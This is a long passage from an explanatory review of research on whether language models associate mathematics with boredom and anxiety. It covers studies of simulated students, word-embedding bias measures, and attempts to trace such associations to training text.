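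Alternatively, when a model is asked for the first words that come to mind, its answers may accurately reflect how people talk. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, found support for this in word embeddings. These are a simpler technology that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. Using an embedding trained on web text, they reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people. "Bias" here does not necessarily mean a fault. Some of the biases were morally neutral, such as those about insects and flowers. Others, about race or gender, were problematic, and some simply reflected facts, such as how many women work in a given career.

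The link from "math" to "boring" does not fit neatly into any of these groups. Like a dislike of insects, it does not directly wrong anyone, but a student who comes to share it may lose more than someone who dislikes insects.

In a blog post about a draft of that paper, Bryson (2016) gives the reasoning behind it: the meaning of a word is no more or less than how people use it, so associations are part of its meaning. A model that had never linked "math" with "boring" would then have missed something about English. There is also evidence that associations in text can be accurate. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*

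A 2017 paper reports that how strongly occupation names were associated with women in text from different decades closely matched women's actual share of those jobs.

The models' associations with mathematics are hard to check. Statistics exist on how many women work in an occupation, but not on how boring mathematics is, so the best available check is what people say about it. ChatGPT's share of negative words (50%) is close to that of the Italian students, while GPT-3's (61%) is higher and GPT-4's (10%) is far lower. GPT-3 also gave only about two positive words, although many 15-year-olds in PISA called mathematics a favourite subject. The models may be closer to how people write about mathematics online, but the study did not test this. Gariboldi and colleagues take a similar view of a later OpenAI model, which they think reproduces what students generally think about these subjects but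 not the experience behind it.

Even an accurate report can influence its reader. A student who asks a chatbot about math and gets the answer "boring" does not learn who finds it boring, or how many people disagree. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (2016), a paper on gender stereotypes in word embeddings, argues that biases in language can reinforce the psychological status of different groups. Abramski and colleagues make a similar argument about mathematics, suggesting that a model's wording could confirm a student's dislike of it, much as anxious parents can pass on their anxiety, or could imply that math is hard for certain groups. They present this as a question for future research. No students talked with a model in their study, and they leave open whether the associations appear in the text that models ordinarily write.

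"Bias" is therefore a fair word for the results if it means only that GPT-3 and ChatGPT consistently rated mathematics below most other things. The study does not show that the associations were inaccurate or harmed anyone. "Boring" is easier to call inaccurate than "difficult", because it presents one common reaction as a property of the subject. Abramski and colleagues doubt that future models will ever be free of bias, and think that complete freedom from it might not be desirable, since some biases help a system learn and decide efficiently.

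### One company's models and Italian students

All three models came from OpenAI, so their results are weak evidence about language models in general. Abramski and colleagues later collected associations from models made by three other companies, but did not examine mathematics again.

The models responded to an English instruction about "math", while the students responded in Italian to "matematica". A difference between GPT-4 and the students could therefore come from the language, the country or the three schools, as well as from the model. English-speaking students would have made a better comparison.

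Abramski and colleagues write that the students responded to the same ten cues as the models, but only six of the ten cues that every student saw in 2019 were also on the models' list: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, art and school. The students were never given "science" as a cue. This does not directly affect the figures for "math", but it weakens the comparison between science and mathematics across students and models.

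The exact models the team tested are also uncertain. They call their GPT-3 model "DaVinci", a name OpenAI used for several versions, some of which it had trained further to follow instructions. The preprint dates the GPT-4 responses to a few days before the model became unavailable in Italy, but the journal version has "available". OpenAI was updating GPT-4 at the time, so the date could affect which version the team tested.

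Nobody can now settle these points by rerunning the study. OpenAI withdrew the DaVinci models in January 2024. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, probably the one in the study, shut down in March 2026. The page gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the remaining standard versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

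## Do later models repeat the pattern, and do they reproduce math anxiety?

Later models repeat the pattern only in part. When researchers told them to answer as Italian students, GPT-3.5 rated mathematics higher than most other words, GPT-4o gave mixed results, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, associated mathematics with negative words. All three could fill in a math anxiety questionnaire, but their scores were much less closely related to their word associations than real students' scores were to theirs. This evidence comes from three studies by Stella's group at Trento, two of which use the same data.

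### The role prompt

Unlike the 2023 study, the later ones use simulated students. The researchers tell the model to answer as a student with a particular profile, and repeat this with many profiles. Each simulated student has its own associations and questionnaire score, so the researchers can check whether the two are correlated as they are in people.

Ciringione and colleagues wrote the prompt in Italian. They told the model that it was a male or female Italian student between 18 and 25, in the last year of high school or one of the three years of a bachelor's degree, and at one of five socio-economic levels. They drew these details at random instead of copying them from real participants. They ended the prompt with a reminder that the answers should be "original, creative, and consistent with your unique characteristics". Each simulated student then filled in the Math Anxiety Scale, gave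 three associations for each of 40 cue words and rated all the words, as the human students did.

The profile contains nothing about mathematics, such as grades, memories of lessons or level of anxiety, so the model has to fill these in from a few demographic facts. The request for originality also conflicts with the purpose of a free association task, because a model that avoids obvious answers may avoid "boring". The researchers revised the prompt several times because early versions produced incomplete answers or the same answers to every question, so some of the resemblance to human data comes from this tuning.

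### Anxiety scores and associations

Ciringione and colleagues compared two groups of psychology students (70 and 57 after exclusions) with 300 students simulated by GPT-3.5 and 300 simulated by GPT-4o. Total scores on the 23-item questionnaire can range from 23 to 115.

The simulated students reported more math anxiety than the real ones. The real groups of 70 and 57 students averaged 49 and 52 points, while GPT-4o's simulated students averaged 62 and GPT-3.5's averaged 74. The simulated students' scores also varied much less. The middle half of GPT-3.5's scores fell between 71 and 77, compared with 39 to 57 for the real group of 70.

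To find out whether anxiety goes with associations, the researchers built a separate network for each student and fitted a regression of this form:

anxiety score = b₀ + b₁ × (links of "anxiety") + b₂ × (rating of "anxiety") + b₃ × (rating of "math")

Some versions also included the number of links of "math". The fitting procedure chooses the values of b that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The usual measure of success is R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for:

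R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a student's actual score, ŷᵢ the predicted score and ȳ the group's average. If the formula predicts no better than the average does, R² is 0. If it predicts every score exactly, R² is 1, or 100%. The results were as follows:

| Part of the anxiety score | 70 students | 57 students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 23.8% | 34.7% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
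| Evaluation | 19.9% | 40.5% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Everyday and social | 19.2% | 27.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Passive observation | 18.5% | 13.1% | 1.7% | 15.4% |

In their discussion, Ciringione and colleagues report a range of 1% to 2.9% for both models, apart from the 15.4% figure. That range understates GPT-4o's results, which also included 7.2% for total anxiety and 5.4% for evaluation.

The 15.4% deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because it is higher than the figure for the group of 57. Small groups also inflate R², since a formula with several terms can fit some of the noise. The standard correction for a group of n people and k predictors is

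adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

With the three predictors in the published table, the corrected figures for passive observation are about 15% for the 70 students, 8% for the 57 students and 15% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's associations were therefore about as closely related to its anxiety scores as the students' were to theirs on this facet, but not on the others. GPT-3.5 fell far short of the students on every facet.

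In both groups of real students, the most reliable predictor of math anxiety was the number of links "anxiety" had. Each cue receives at most three responses, so any links beyond three must come from students giving "anxiety" as a response to other cues, such as "exam". As one might expect, students who thought of anxiety in response to many different cues reported more math anxiety.

Students' ratings of "math" were not consistently linked to their anxiety scores. Among the 70 students, the rating had no significant correlation with any part of the anxiety score. Among the 57, a low rating went with more evaluation anxiety in the regression. The link was more consistent in GPT-4o, whose simulated students had higher total scores (a correlation of −0.23) and higher passive observation scores (−0.38) when they rated "math" lower. A group of 70 is slightly too small for a correlation of −0.23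 to count as significant, so the students may have had a similar link that the test missed. Among GPT-3.5's simulated students, those with higher scores instead linked "math" to slightly fewer words.

### Mathematics and other school subjects

Ciringione and colleagues also split the 70 students and each set of simulated students at the median anxiety score, then built one network for each half. Both halves of the human group rated mathematics as negative and linked it mainly to negative or neutral words, such as "equations", "exam" and "grade". The high-anxiety half of GPT-4o's simulated students did much the same. Its low-anxiety half and both GPT-3.5 halves rated mathematics as positive.

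GPT-3.5's simulated students reported far more math anxiety than real ones, yet rated mathematics more favourably. Most of its "low-anxiety" students would have counted as highly anxious among the 70 real students. These answers are hard to see as a coherent picture of an anxious student, although a "positive" rating here means only that mathematics scored above the model's other words.

The frames around the positive ratings were mostly neutral but still contained some negative words, such as "equation" and "problem". The frames also included "number theory" and "differential geometry", which no real psychology student mentioned. *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026) also found that a simulated student could seem too knowledgeable. In that study, 15 trainee teachers practised with a language model playing Josh, a fifth-grader looking for a fraction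 between 2/3 and 7/8. They reported that Josh sometimes talked too much or was "too smart" to be convincing.

Gariboldi and colleagues used nearly the same prompt with gpt-oss-20b. Their data cover 606 people and 388 simulated students, with the simulated students matched in number to the psychology undergraduates, the northern Italian high-school students and 10 physics undergraduates. This time the simulated psychology students gave mathematics a strongly negative aura, as the real ones did. In both groups, the aura was more negative in the high-anxiety half. The real physics undergraduates framed mathematics positively, as researchers had in 2019.

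Statistics had the worst reputation of any subject. All six groups in Ciringione and colleagues' study framed it negatively, including the simulated students who liked mathematics. In Gariboldi and colleagues' data, even the physics undergraduates associated it with "exam", "panic" and "cry", and gpt-oss-20b was more negative about it than people were. Only the real high-school students with low anxiety framed it neutrally.

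Science again showed the opposite pattern to mathematics, with gpt-oss-20b framing it positively in every simulated group, as people did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also framed science positively throughout, while the high-anxiety students among the 70 were neutral about it and associated it with words such as "hard". Computer science fell between the two. Real psychology students found it "difficult" and "complicated", whereas gpt-oss-20b was slightly more positive and associated it with "creativity" and "innovation".

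The negative associations did not extend to everything connected with school, and they did not always match human opinion. Real psychology students framed "teacher" and "professor" negatively, mostly because of exams and mathematics, but simulated psychology students framed "teacher" positively and "professor" neutrally. Every human group linked "scientist" with "crazy", but gpt-oss-20b did not. We would not expect these gaps if models simply repeated the stereotypes people hold.

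### Can a role reverse the result?

GPT-3.5 rated "math" as negative in 2023 when it was given no role, but a later version rated it as positive when given one. This reversal is a good reason not to treat the associations from any single prompt as the model's fixed view.

However, the role may not be the cause, because other things changed too. The 2023 instruction was in English and the later one in Italian, and OpenAI had updated the model in between. The later prompt also asked for originality, and its cue list included "anxiety", "psychopathology" and "exam", which could make mathematics look better by comparison. The list cannot explain why GPT-3.5 differed from the real students, who saw the same list and still rated mathematics as negative, but it could explain part of the difference between GPT-3.5's two results. Repeating the Italian task without the role would help isolate the role's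 effect, but no published study appears to have done this.

Comparing roles within one model gives somewhat better evidence. Gariboldi and colleagues changed little in the prompt for gpt-oss-20b except the student's course and year, and the framing of "physics" changed too. The framing was broadly negative or ambivalent for simulated psychology students, as for real ones, but neutral for simulated physics students. It was positive for simulated high-school students with high anxiety, but negative for their real counterparts. The neutral result may partly reflect a lack of data, because there were only ten simulated physics students and the method labels any word with fewer than three ratings as neutral.

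A role can also distort answers in ways researchers did not intend. Zhang and Ma give the example of telling a model that it is 65, which may also make it answer as someone who is retired, in poor health or on a lower income, because these go together in text. Similarly, "low socio-economic conditions" could bring in assumptions about schooling and grades. If simulated students from poorer backgrounds then produced more negative words for mathematics, the result might reflect a stereotype about poor students rather than anything known about their attitudes.

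### The overlap between mathematics and anxiety

In the data of Gariboldi and colleagues, students and simulations differ most clearly in the Jaccard overlap between the frames of "mathematics" and "anxiety". The overlap was 0.13 for psychology students with high math anxiety, between 0.02 and 0.04 for human groups with low math anxiety, and below 0.02 for every simulated group.

By the published counts, "mathematics" has 179 neighbours and "anxiety" has 252 in the high-anxiety psychology network, so an overlap of 0.13 means that they share about 50 words. If both sets were drawn at random from the network's 3,475 words, we would expect them to share about 13. In the low-anxiety psychology network, the two frames share at most about 16 words, against 12 expected by chance. This comparison is rough, since well-connected words are more likely to be shared. The frames from gpt-oss-20b are much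 smaller, and an overlap below 0.02 means that they share at most one or two words.

The overlap rises sharply with math anxiety in people but not in the simulations. Although the simulated high-anxiety students gave mathematics a more negative aura, they did not place anxiety in the same part of the network.

A similar gap exists for exams. *Complex networks map test anxiety and wellbeing levels in students and ChatGPT* (Franchino, Gariboldi and colleagues, 2026) found an overlap between "exam" and "anxiety" of more than 0.13 in highly anxious students, while the simulated groups rarely exceeded 0.04. However, gpt-oss-20b's associations with "exam" itself were at least as negative as people's. Low-anxiety psychology students associated "exam" with some positive words, including "satisfaction" and "determination", and their simulated counterparts produced fewer of these. In response to "anxiety",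 people more often named situations, such as school, exams and grades, while the model tended to produce clinical or emotional terms, such as "panic" and "stress".

Franchino and colleagues analysed the same public dataset as Gariboldi and colleagues, so neither study independently confirms the other. The dataset probably also includes many of the students Ciringione and colleagues studied, since two of the cue lists closely match.

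The human and simulated students also did not see the same cues. Franchino and colleagues write that gpt-oss-20b received "the same academic cue set", but their list of materials shows that all simulated students received one list of 40 words, while the psychology students received four different lists over the years. The other lists added cues such as "failure", "stress", "fear" and "panic". If a student responds to "failure" with "mathematics" and "anxiety", then "failure" becomes a word shared by the frames of both. The simulated students never received these added cues, so some of their lower overlap may come from the cue list.

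Students in the high-anxiety and low-anxiety halves saw the same mixture of cue lists, so the lists do not easily explain the difference between them. This makes the human result more secure than the comparison with the model. The data are public, so anyone could improve that comparison by recalculating the overlap for only the students who saw the same 40 words as gpt-oss-20b.

Gariboldi and colleagues found another possible sign of anxiety in how concrete the associations were. They used published ratings of how far each word refers to something people can perceive with their senses, and compared each frame with random lists of words. Among highly anxious psychology and high-school students, the words around mathematics were less concrete than the random lists, by 0.21 and 0.26 points respectively on a five-point scale. The simulated groups showed no significant difference for mathematics,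 but effects this small would be harder to detect in the simulations' smaller frames.

The researchers also describe the model's frames for "science" as unusually abstract, by 0.32 to 0.48 points. Real psychology students' frames were abstract too, by 0.17 and 0.18 points. The contrast is strongest with the high-school students from the 2019 study, who responded to a different set of cues.

### Missing emotion or missing information?

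Ciringione and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o lack the emotional and bodily experience through which anxiety reorganises people's associations. The models may well lack such experience, but more mundane causes would produce much the same results.

One is the lack of variation. If nearly all of GPT-3.5's simulated students have similar scores and similar networks, a regression has little to explain. "Anxiety" had between five and six links in the average simulated network, with a standard deviation of only about 0.6 for GPT-3.5 and 0.5 for GPT-4o, compared with 1.9 and 2.9 in the two groups of human students.

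Another possible explanation is that the profiles contain little information. A real student's questionnaire answers and associations come from one person with one history, while a simulated student's may be connected only by the profile. Ciringione and colleagues do not state whether the model had access to its questionnaire answers when it produced its associations. If it did not, only age, sex, year of study and family background could link the two, and those facts would probably not predict much in people either.

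Zhang and Ma gave models different amounts of information about real survey respondents and compared the models' answers to a personality questionnaire with each person's own. Demographic facts alone predicted individual answers poorly. Adding the person's answers to closely related questions worked nearly as well as adding everything the researchers had. The study did not test math anxiety, but profiles that describe a student's experiences of mathematics might also improve simulations of it, because two students of the same age and course can have very different experiences.

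Even with the richest profiles, the questionnaire items related to the underlying traits differently in the models than in people, and often more strongly. Zhang and Ma's tests included models from 2026, such as DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, so this limitation is not confined to OpenAI's older systems.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) measured attitudes to a way of speaking that people associate with young Dutch speakers of varied ethnic backgrounds, both indirectly, through associations, and directly, through ratings. The two measures were more strongly related in language models than in people. A model's answers on different tests are therefore not always weakly related, and the weak links in the math anxiety studies may depend on the prompt and the task.

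The safest conclusion from the three Trento studies is that a model can produce words expressing dislike of mathematics, and a high anxiety score, without the link between the two that exists in people. We don't yet know whether a better prompt could produce that link. Even if one could, a human-like pattern in the answers would not by itself show that the model felt anxious.

This matters for schools even without an answer to the question about emotion. Ciringione and colleagues warn that a teacher who relied on simulated students to identify math anxiety might overlook real distress. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier interviews in which teachers who had tutored simulated students said the students lacked emotional responsiveness and used language that was uniformly too complex.

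### Models released in 2026 and other languages

No published study appears to have given this task, with mathematics as the subject, to a model released in 2026, with or without a role. The newest model with published results is gpt-oss-20b. Researchers have described the framing of mathematics in only five models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b. All five come from OpenAI, and the instructions were in English or Italian. It is unknown how Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra would respond.

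The closest thing to a test in several languages is the dataset in *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (Haim, Haim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected associations and ratings from 518 people in Austria, the United States, Singapore and Italy, with "mathematics" among the ten cues. They then had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Chinese model from July 2025, do the tasks with profiles based on the participants. They were studying creativity and used the model only as a baseline for the human networks. The human networks differed between the more and less creative groups, but the model's networks were nearly identical, so a role prompt again failed to reproduce a difference between people.

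The data are public and could supply the missing comparison of attitudes to mathematics in German, English and Italian. The human groups would need careful handling, however, because 84 of the 132 Austrian participants were training to teach mathematics or informatics and probably like mathematics more than most students do. Stella is also a co-author of this study.

Research on associations without a role still relies on older models. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (November 2026) uses the "LLM World of Words" data from 2024. Newer models have been tested for other stereotypes. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Fable 5, between May and July 2026 by giving them phrases about hobbies, toys and personality and checking which gender they attributed to the writer. The models differed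 greatly, so one company's models are a poor basis for predicting how the others would treat mathematics.

How researchers ask may matter more than which model or language they use. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compares the gender associations of eight models with surveys from four countries. When researchers asked directly, the models agreed well with the local surveys, with an average correlation of 0.81 among five general-purpose models. Asking indirectly lowered the correlation by about 0.23, a larger effect than switching between any two models, nationalities or prompt languages. A new model could likewise give pleasant associations for "math" when asked directly and still describe mathematics as an ordeal in a story about school.

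It is also unclear whether to expect newer models to do better. Abramski and colleagues suggested in 2023 that advances in language models might make them less biased. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that human-like social and cognitive biases instead intensify from one generation of models to the next. In the Straattaal study, the larger and newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally had the strongest associations between Straattaal and a migration background.

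The results for mathematics fit neither trend. Without a role, OpenAI's models became more positive about mathematics from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With the Italian student role, they became more negative. GPT-3.5 rated mathematics positively, GPT-4o gave it mixed ratings, and gpt-oss-20b gave it a negative aura. But gpt-oss-20b is a small model designed to run on modest hardware, so the fact that it is newer than GPT-4o may have little to do with the difference.

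## How could human text give a model these associations?

The usual explanation is that the models learned their negative associations with mathematics from human writing. In the 2023 study, Abramski and colleagues wrote that language models reflect "the tone of the language that we use to talk about math", so they expected to find negative associations. But they did not measure the tone of any text, and OpenAI has not published the text it used to train GPT-3, ChatGPT or GPT-4.

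Human text is almost certainly the source of these associations in some sense, because a model that has only been through the first stage of training has no other source of information about mathematics. It is less clear which text is responsible, whether the model reproduces or exaggerates its tone, and how much the researchers' instruction adds. The answers matter in practice because, for example, deleting students' complaints from the training text would achieve little if the words came mainly from articles about math anxiety.

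### Words that keep company

A model that predicts text well has to learn which words tend to appear together. A standard measure of this is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of text windows (stretches of, say, ten words) that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y.

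In an invented collection of a million windows, "math" appears in 1,000, "boring" in 500, and both in 10. If the words occurred independently, we would expect them to share 1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 windows. The pair is 20 times as common as chance would predict, so its PMI is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. That is a strong association, even though 99% of the windows with "math" do not contain "boring".

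Now suppose that "number" appears in 20,000 windows, 100 of them with "math". It appears with "math" ten times as often as "boring" does, but because "number" is common everywhere, this is only five times the chance level, or 2.3 bits. Respondents would say "number" if they chose the word that appears most often with "math", and "boring" if they chose the most distinctive one. People in a free association task don't go by frequency alone, or they would answer "the" to almost everything. A model trained on their writing could therefore readily produce "boring" even if complaints made up only a small part of its training text about mathematics.

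PMI is a crude measure. It counts "math is not boring" the same as "math is boring". It also exaggerates the association between rare pairs of words. A word that occurs only once in the collection, next to "math", gets a PMI of about 10 bits. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) used PMI to look for stereotypes in sentences written by people and by language models. To limit this exaggeration, it counted only pairs that occurred together at least three times. In both sets of sentences, words for men were associated with violence, work and physical activity.

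Language models predict each word from everything before it, not just from counts of word pairs, so "boring" may be likely in a teenager's diary and very unlikely in a university prospectus, even if both have just mentioned math. In their 2025 paper on association networks, Abramski and colleagues warn against confusing these with networks of words that occur together in text. The PMI of "math" and "boring" would show that the association was there to be learned, but not how often a particular model would produce it.

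### The evidence from word vectors

Word embeddings provided the first good evidence that a program can learn people's associations from text alone. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and similar words have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

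The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses these cosines to compare two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. X might contain words for mathematics and Y words for the arts, while A contains words for men and B words for women. For each target word w, one first calculates how much closer it is to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

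The effect size is then

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose two mathematics words score 0.08 and 0.04, and two arts words score −0.02 and −0.06. The means, 0.06 and −0.04, differ by 0.10. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.062, so d is about 1.6. This would count as a very large effect, since the maximum is about 2, although the cosines differ only slightly. To check whether chance could explain such a result, the researchers repeatedly reshuffle the target words between X and Y and count how often the difference is at least as large.

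Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first draft of the 2017 paper on word embeddings discussed earlier, applied the test to an embedding trained on 840 billion words and word fragments from the web. They took their word lists from psychologists' studies with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much faster people sort words when the pairing fits their associations. The two methods gave these effect sizes:

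| Comparison | People | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers rather than insects with pleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments rather than weapons with pleasant words | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics rather than arts with male words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science rather than arts with male words | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The columns agree in direction, but the sizes of the figures are not comparable. The figures for people depend on how much individuals differ, while the figures for the embedding depend on how much words differ.

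The first two rows are most relevant to the association with "boring". The embedding was trained only on text, yet it placed insects and weapons nearer to words like "filth" and "agony" than flowers and instruments were. So text can carry information about how pleasant people find something. The row about mathematics concerns only gender. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues did not test whether mathematics was closer than the arts to unpleasant words, although they already had the word lists needed.

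Even the gender result only compares mathematics with the arts, so it could arise because arts words lean towards women while mathematics words lean neither way. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises caution with the test, citing a proof that it systematically overestimates bias.

### Mathematics and gender in books and conversation

The link between mathematics and men also appears in text from outside the web. In *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied seven collections containing over 65 million words, including parents' talk with small children, children's books, films and telephone conversations between adults. They trained a separate embedding on each collection and found that words for men were closer to mathematics and words for women were closer to reading, with a pooled effect size of 0.55.

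The effect had the same direction in all seven collections, but it was significant on its own only in the adult telephone calls from 1990 and 1991, where it was 1.62. The others ranged from 0.17 in adult books to 0.69 in children's films and television. Without the telephone calls, the pooled effect falls to about 0.39, which is still more than twice its standard error. The association seems to be widespread but modest, and one collection contributes a good deal of its apparent strength. Much of the material is also old, since most of the books date from before 1923. Because the word lists had to suit toddlers, the mathematics words include "puzzle" and "count", which few people find frightening.

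Lewis, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues examined 247 popular contemporary children's books in *What might books be teaching young children about gender?* and found that words for emotions tended to have feminine associations and words for tools masculine ones. Prystawski and colleagues (2022) analysed 4,875 conversations between North American children aged one to five and their caregivers. The words that girls and boys heard and used differed in much the way that embeddings trained on news and web pages would predict.

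The strength of such associations also varies by language. Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, measured how strongly text in each language associated men with careers and women with family. They compared this with Implicit Association Test results from about 657,000 people in 39 countries. Speakers tended to have a stronger association when text in their language did, with a correlation of 0.50 for film and television subtitles and 0.48 for Wikipedia. Text in English and Italian may likewise differ in how negative it is about mathematics.

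Lewis and Lupyan caution that the data on people do not establish whether hearing a stereotype makes someone hold it. People may learn what to think from what they read, they may write what they already think, or a third factor may shape both. The direction is much clearer for a language model, since the text existed before the model did.

### Models with public training text

A vector from 2016 has little in common with a chatbot of 2026, so the training text of a recent model would be better evidence. For most models, the developers keep that text private. The main exception is OLMo, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI publishes together with all their training data.

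Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, used the first OLMo model to trace associations between gender and 220 occupations. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents from the training text and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned it. They then had the model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and counted the gendered words in millions of responses. In the training text, only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones.

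Their main measure is how far an occupation's gendered words are from an even split, so 75% male words and 75% female words both score 0.25. The average was 0.25 in the training text and 0.35 in the output of the model before chat training. For computing and mathematics jobs, which leaned heavily towards men, it rose from 0.32 to 0.37. The model reproduced the pattern in its training text and made it stronger, though some of the increase could be due to the counting method. The researchers counted individual sentences in the training text but whole responses from the model, and discarded responses that mentioned both genders.

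If mathematics works the same way, a model trained on text with a mildly negative tone about it could produce text with a distinctly negative one. This study includes no similar count for "math", though. Tone is also more difficult to count than gender, because a word like "hard" can be a complaint, a compliment or a physical description, whereas "she" nearly always refers to someone female.

More recent work gives good evidence that models are also sensitive to how often something occurs in their training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train two newer OLMo models and counted how often 2,000 names of people, places, organisations, artworks and products occurred. They then asked the models which of two names was more popular. The ranking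 derived from the larger model's answers had an average correlation of 0.795 with the counts. Among the rarest names this fell to 0.31, though the correlation with visits to the names' Wikipedia pages was even lower, at 0.10. But the study is correlational, and it tested popularity, which is itself close to a matter of frequency, unlike whether mathematics is boring.

Word counts in the training text can also be a very poor guide to a model's associations. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had a small OLMo 3 model write stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. After the first step of chat training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times as high as before. The text for that step contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and Gadhia and colleagues conclude that this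 surplus is too small to explain the change. The text also linked most of the 15 occupations mainly with men, so someone who had read only the text would probably have predicted a change in the opposite direction.

The two OLMo studies also got different results for the models before chat training. The first OLMo underrepresented women, while OLMo 3 overrepresented them, relative to American labour statistics, in nearly all of the 84 occupations examined. The studies used different prompts, so the models may not really differ in this way. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that one model reflects its training text in the same way as the next.

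Researchers can also trace an association back to the documents that might have produced it. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) describes a method for doing this with the symbols that OLMo-7B associates with different cultures. The method cannot reconstruct the exact contexts in which the model saw each document, because training shuffled the documents.

For models whose training text is secret, the evidence is indirect. *StereoTales* (2026) tested 23 models from ten providers and found that a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. It suggests that the models probably inherited these shared associations from similar training text and chat training methods. This is plausible, since ten companies would be unlikely to arrive at the same stereotypes independently. But models trained partly on AI-written text could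 also have picked them up from one another.

### Why would text about mathematics be negative?

The simplest explanation is that many people dislike mathematics and say so. The text could still be much more negative than people's attitudes in general, because those who write about mathematics are not a random sample.

Posts about mathematics can be more negative than students' overall opinion of it if those who dislike it post more often. Suppose that 40 of 100 students enjoy mathematics and post about it once a year each, 30 dislike it and post five times each, mostly before tests, and 30 don't care and don't post. Then 150 of the 190 posts, or 79%, are negative, although only 30% of the students dislike mathematics. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible and could explain why GPT-3 listed so few positive words although many students like mathematics.

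The word "math" probably makes the selection worse. A proof, an engineering manual or a recipe may use mathematics without containing the word. People mostly use "math" to talk about a school subject, or about something one is good or bad at. A model would then learn its associations with "math" largely from text about classrooms, homework forums and stories about school. If so, cues such as "geometry" or "probability" might produce more favourable associations, though GPT-3 gave low ratings to "equation" and "formula", so the difference could be small.

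A less obvious source is the large amount of text that psychologists, teachers and journalists have written about math anxiety, much of it meant to reduce that anxiety. Every mention of "math anxiety" puts the two words side by side, which might be why words about fear persisted in GPT-4's associations. If so, the model would be reproducing concern about students' fear rather than the fear itself, and removing this text to weaken the association would also remove the advice it contains.

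The instruction may also contribute, and not only because it mentions sentiment. In ordinary writing, a request for the words that "come to your mind" usually precedes a personal reaction, and students are among the people most often asked for their reactions to mathematics. A model capable of quite different continuations for "math" could therefore produce a student's associations because the instruction resembles a classroom survey. The study's other cues, which included "teacher" and "school", cannot have steered the model toward those associations if each cue had its own prompt, as the published instruction suggests.

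Finally, the way models answer can strengthen any tone already present. Vintar and Javoršek point to the lack of opposites in models' answers and to earlier work on gender. In that work, people's associations with "man" and "woman" contained traces of stereotypes, while the model Mistral's were overtly stereotypical, with "makeup", "hair" and "fashion" for women and "job", "career" and "computer" for men. But they also cite a study in which ChatGPT's answers to ordinary questions were less biased than people's. They suggest that the task explains the difference, since chat training prepares a model to answer questions, not to free-associate.

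These explanations could all be true at once. To weigh them, researchers would first have to count how people describe mathematics on the web and in social media, and none of the studies of models' associations with mathematics includes such a count. The public OLMo text makes one feasible. Researchers could search it for "math is boring", "math is fun" and their variants, and sort the results by type of source. They would need to do the same for history and art, because people may call every school subject boring. They could then give the free association task to the model trained on that text.

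### What happens when the text is removed?

Even a perfect match between the training text and the model's output would leave some doubt about which passages caused the association. To settle that, researchers would have to remove passages, retrain the model and see whether the association changed.

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, did this for gender, science and the arts. Their text was twenty years of *New York Times* articles. If B(w) is the WEAT effect size of an embedding trained on all the articles, and B(w̃) the effect size after removing a set of articles p, then the contribution of those articles is

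ΔₚB = B(w) − B(w̃)

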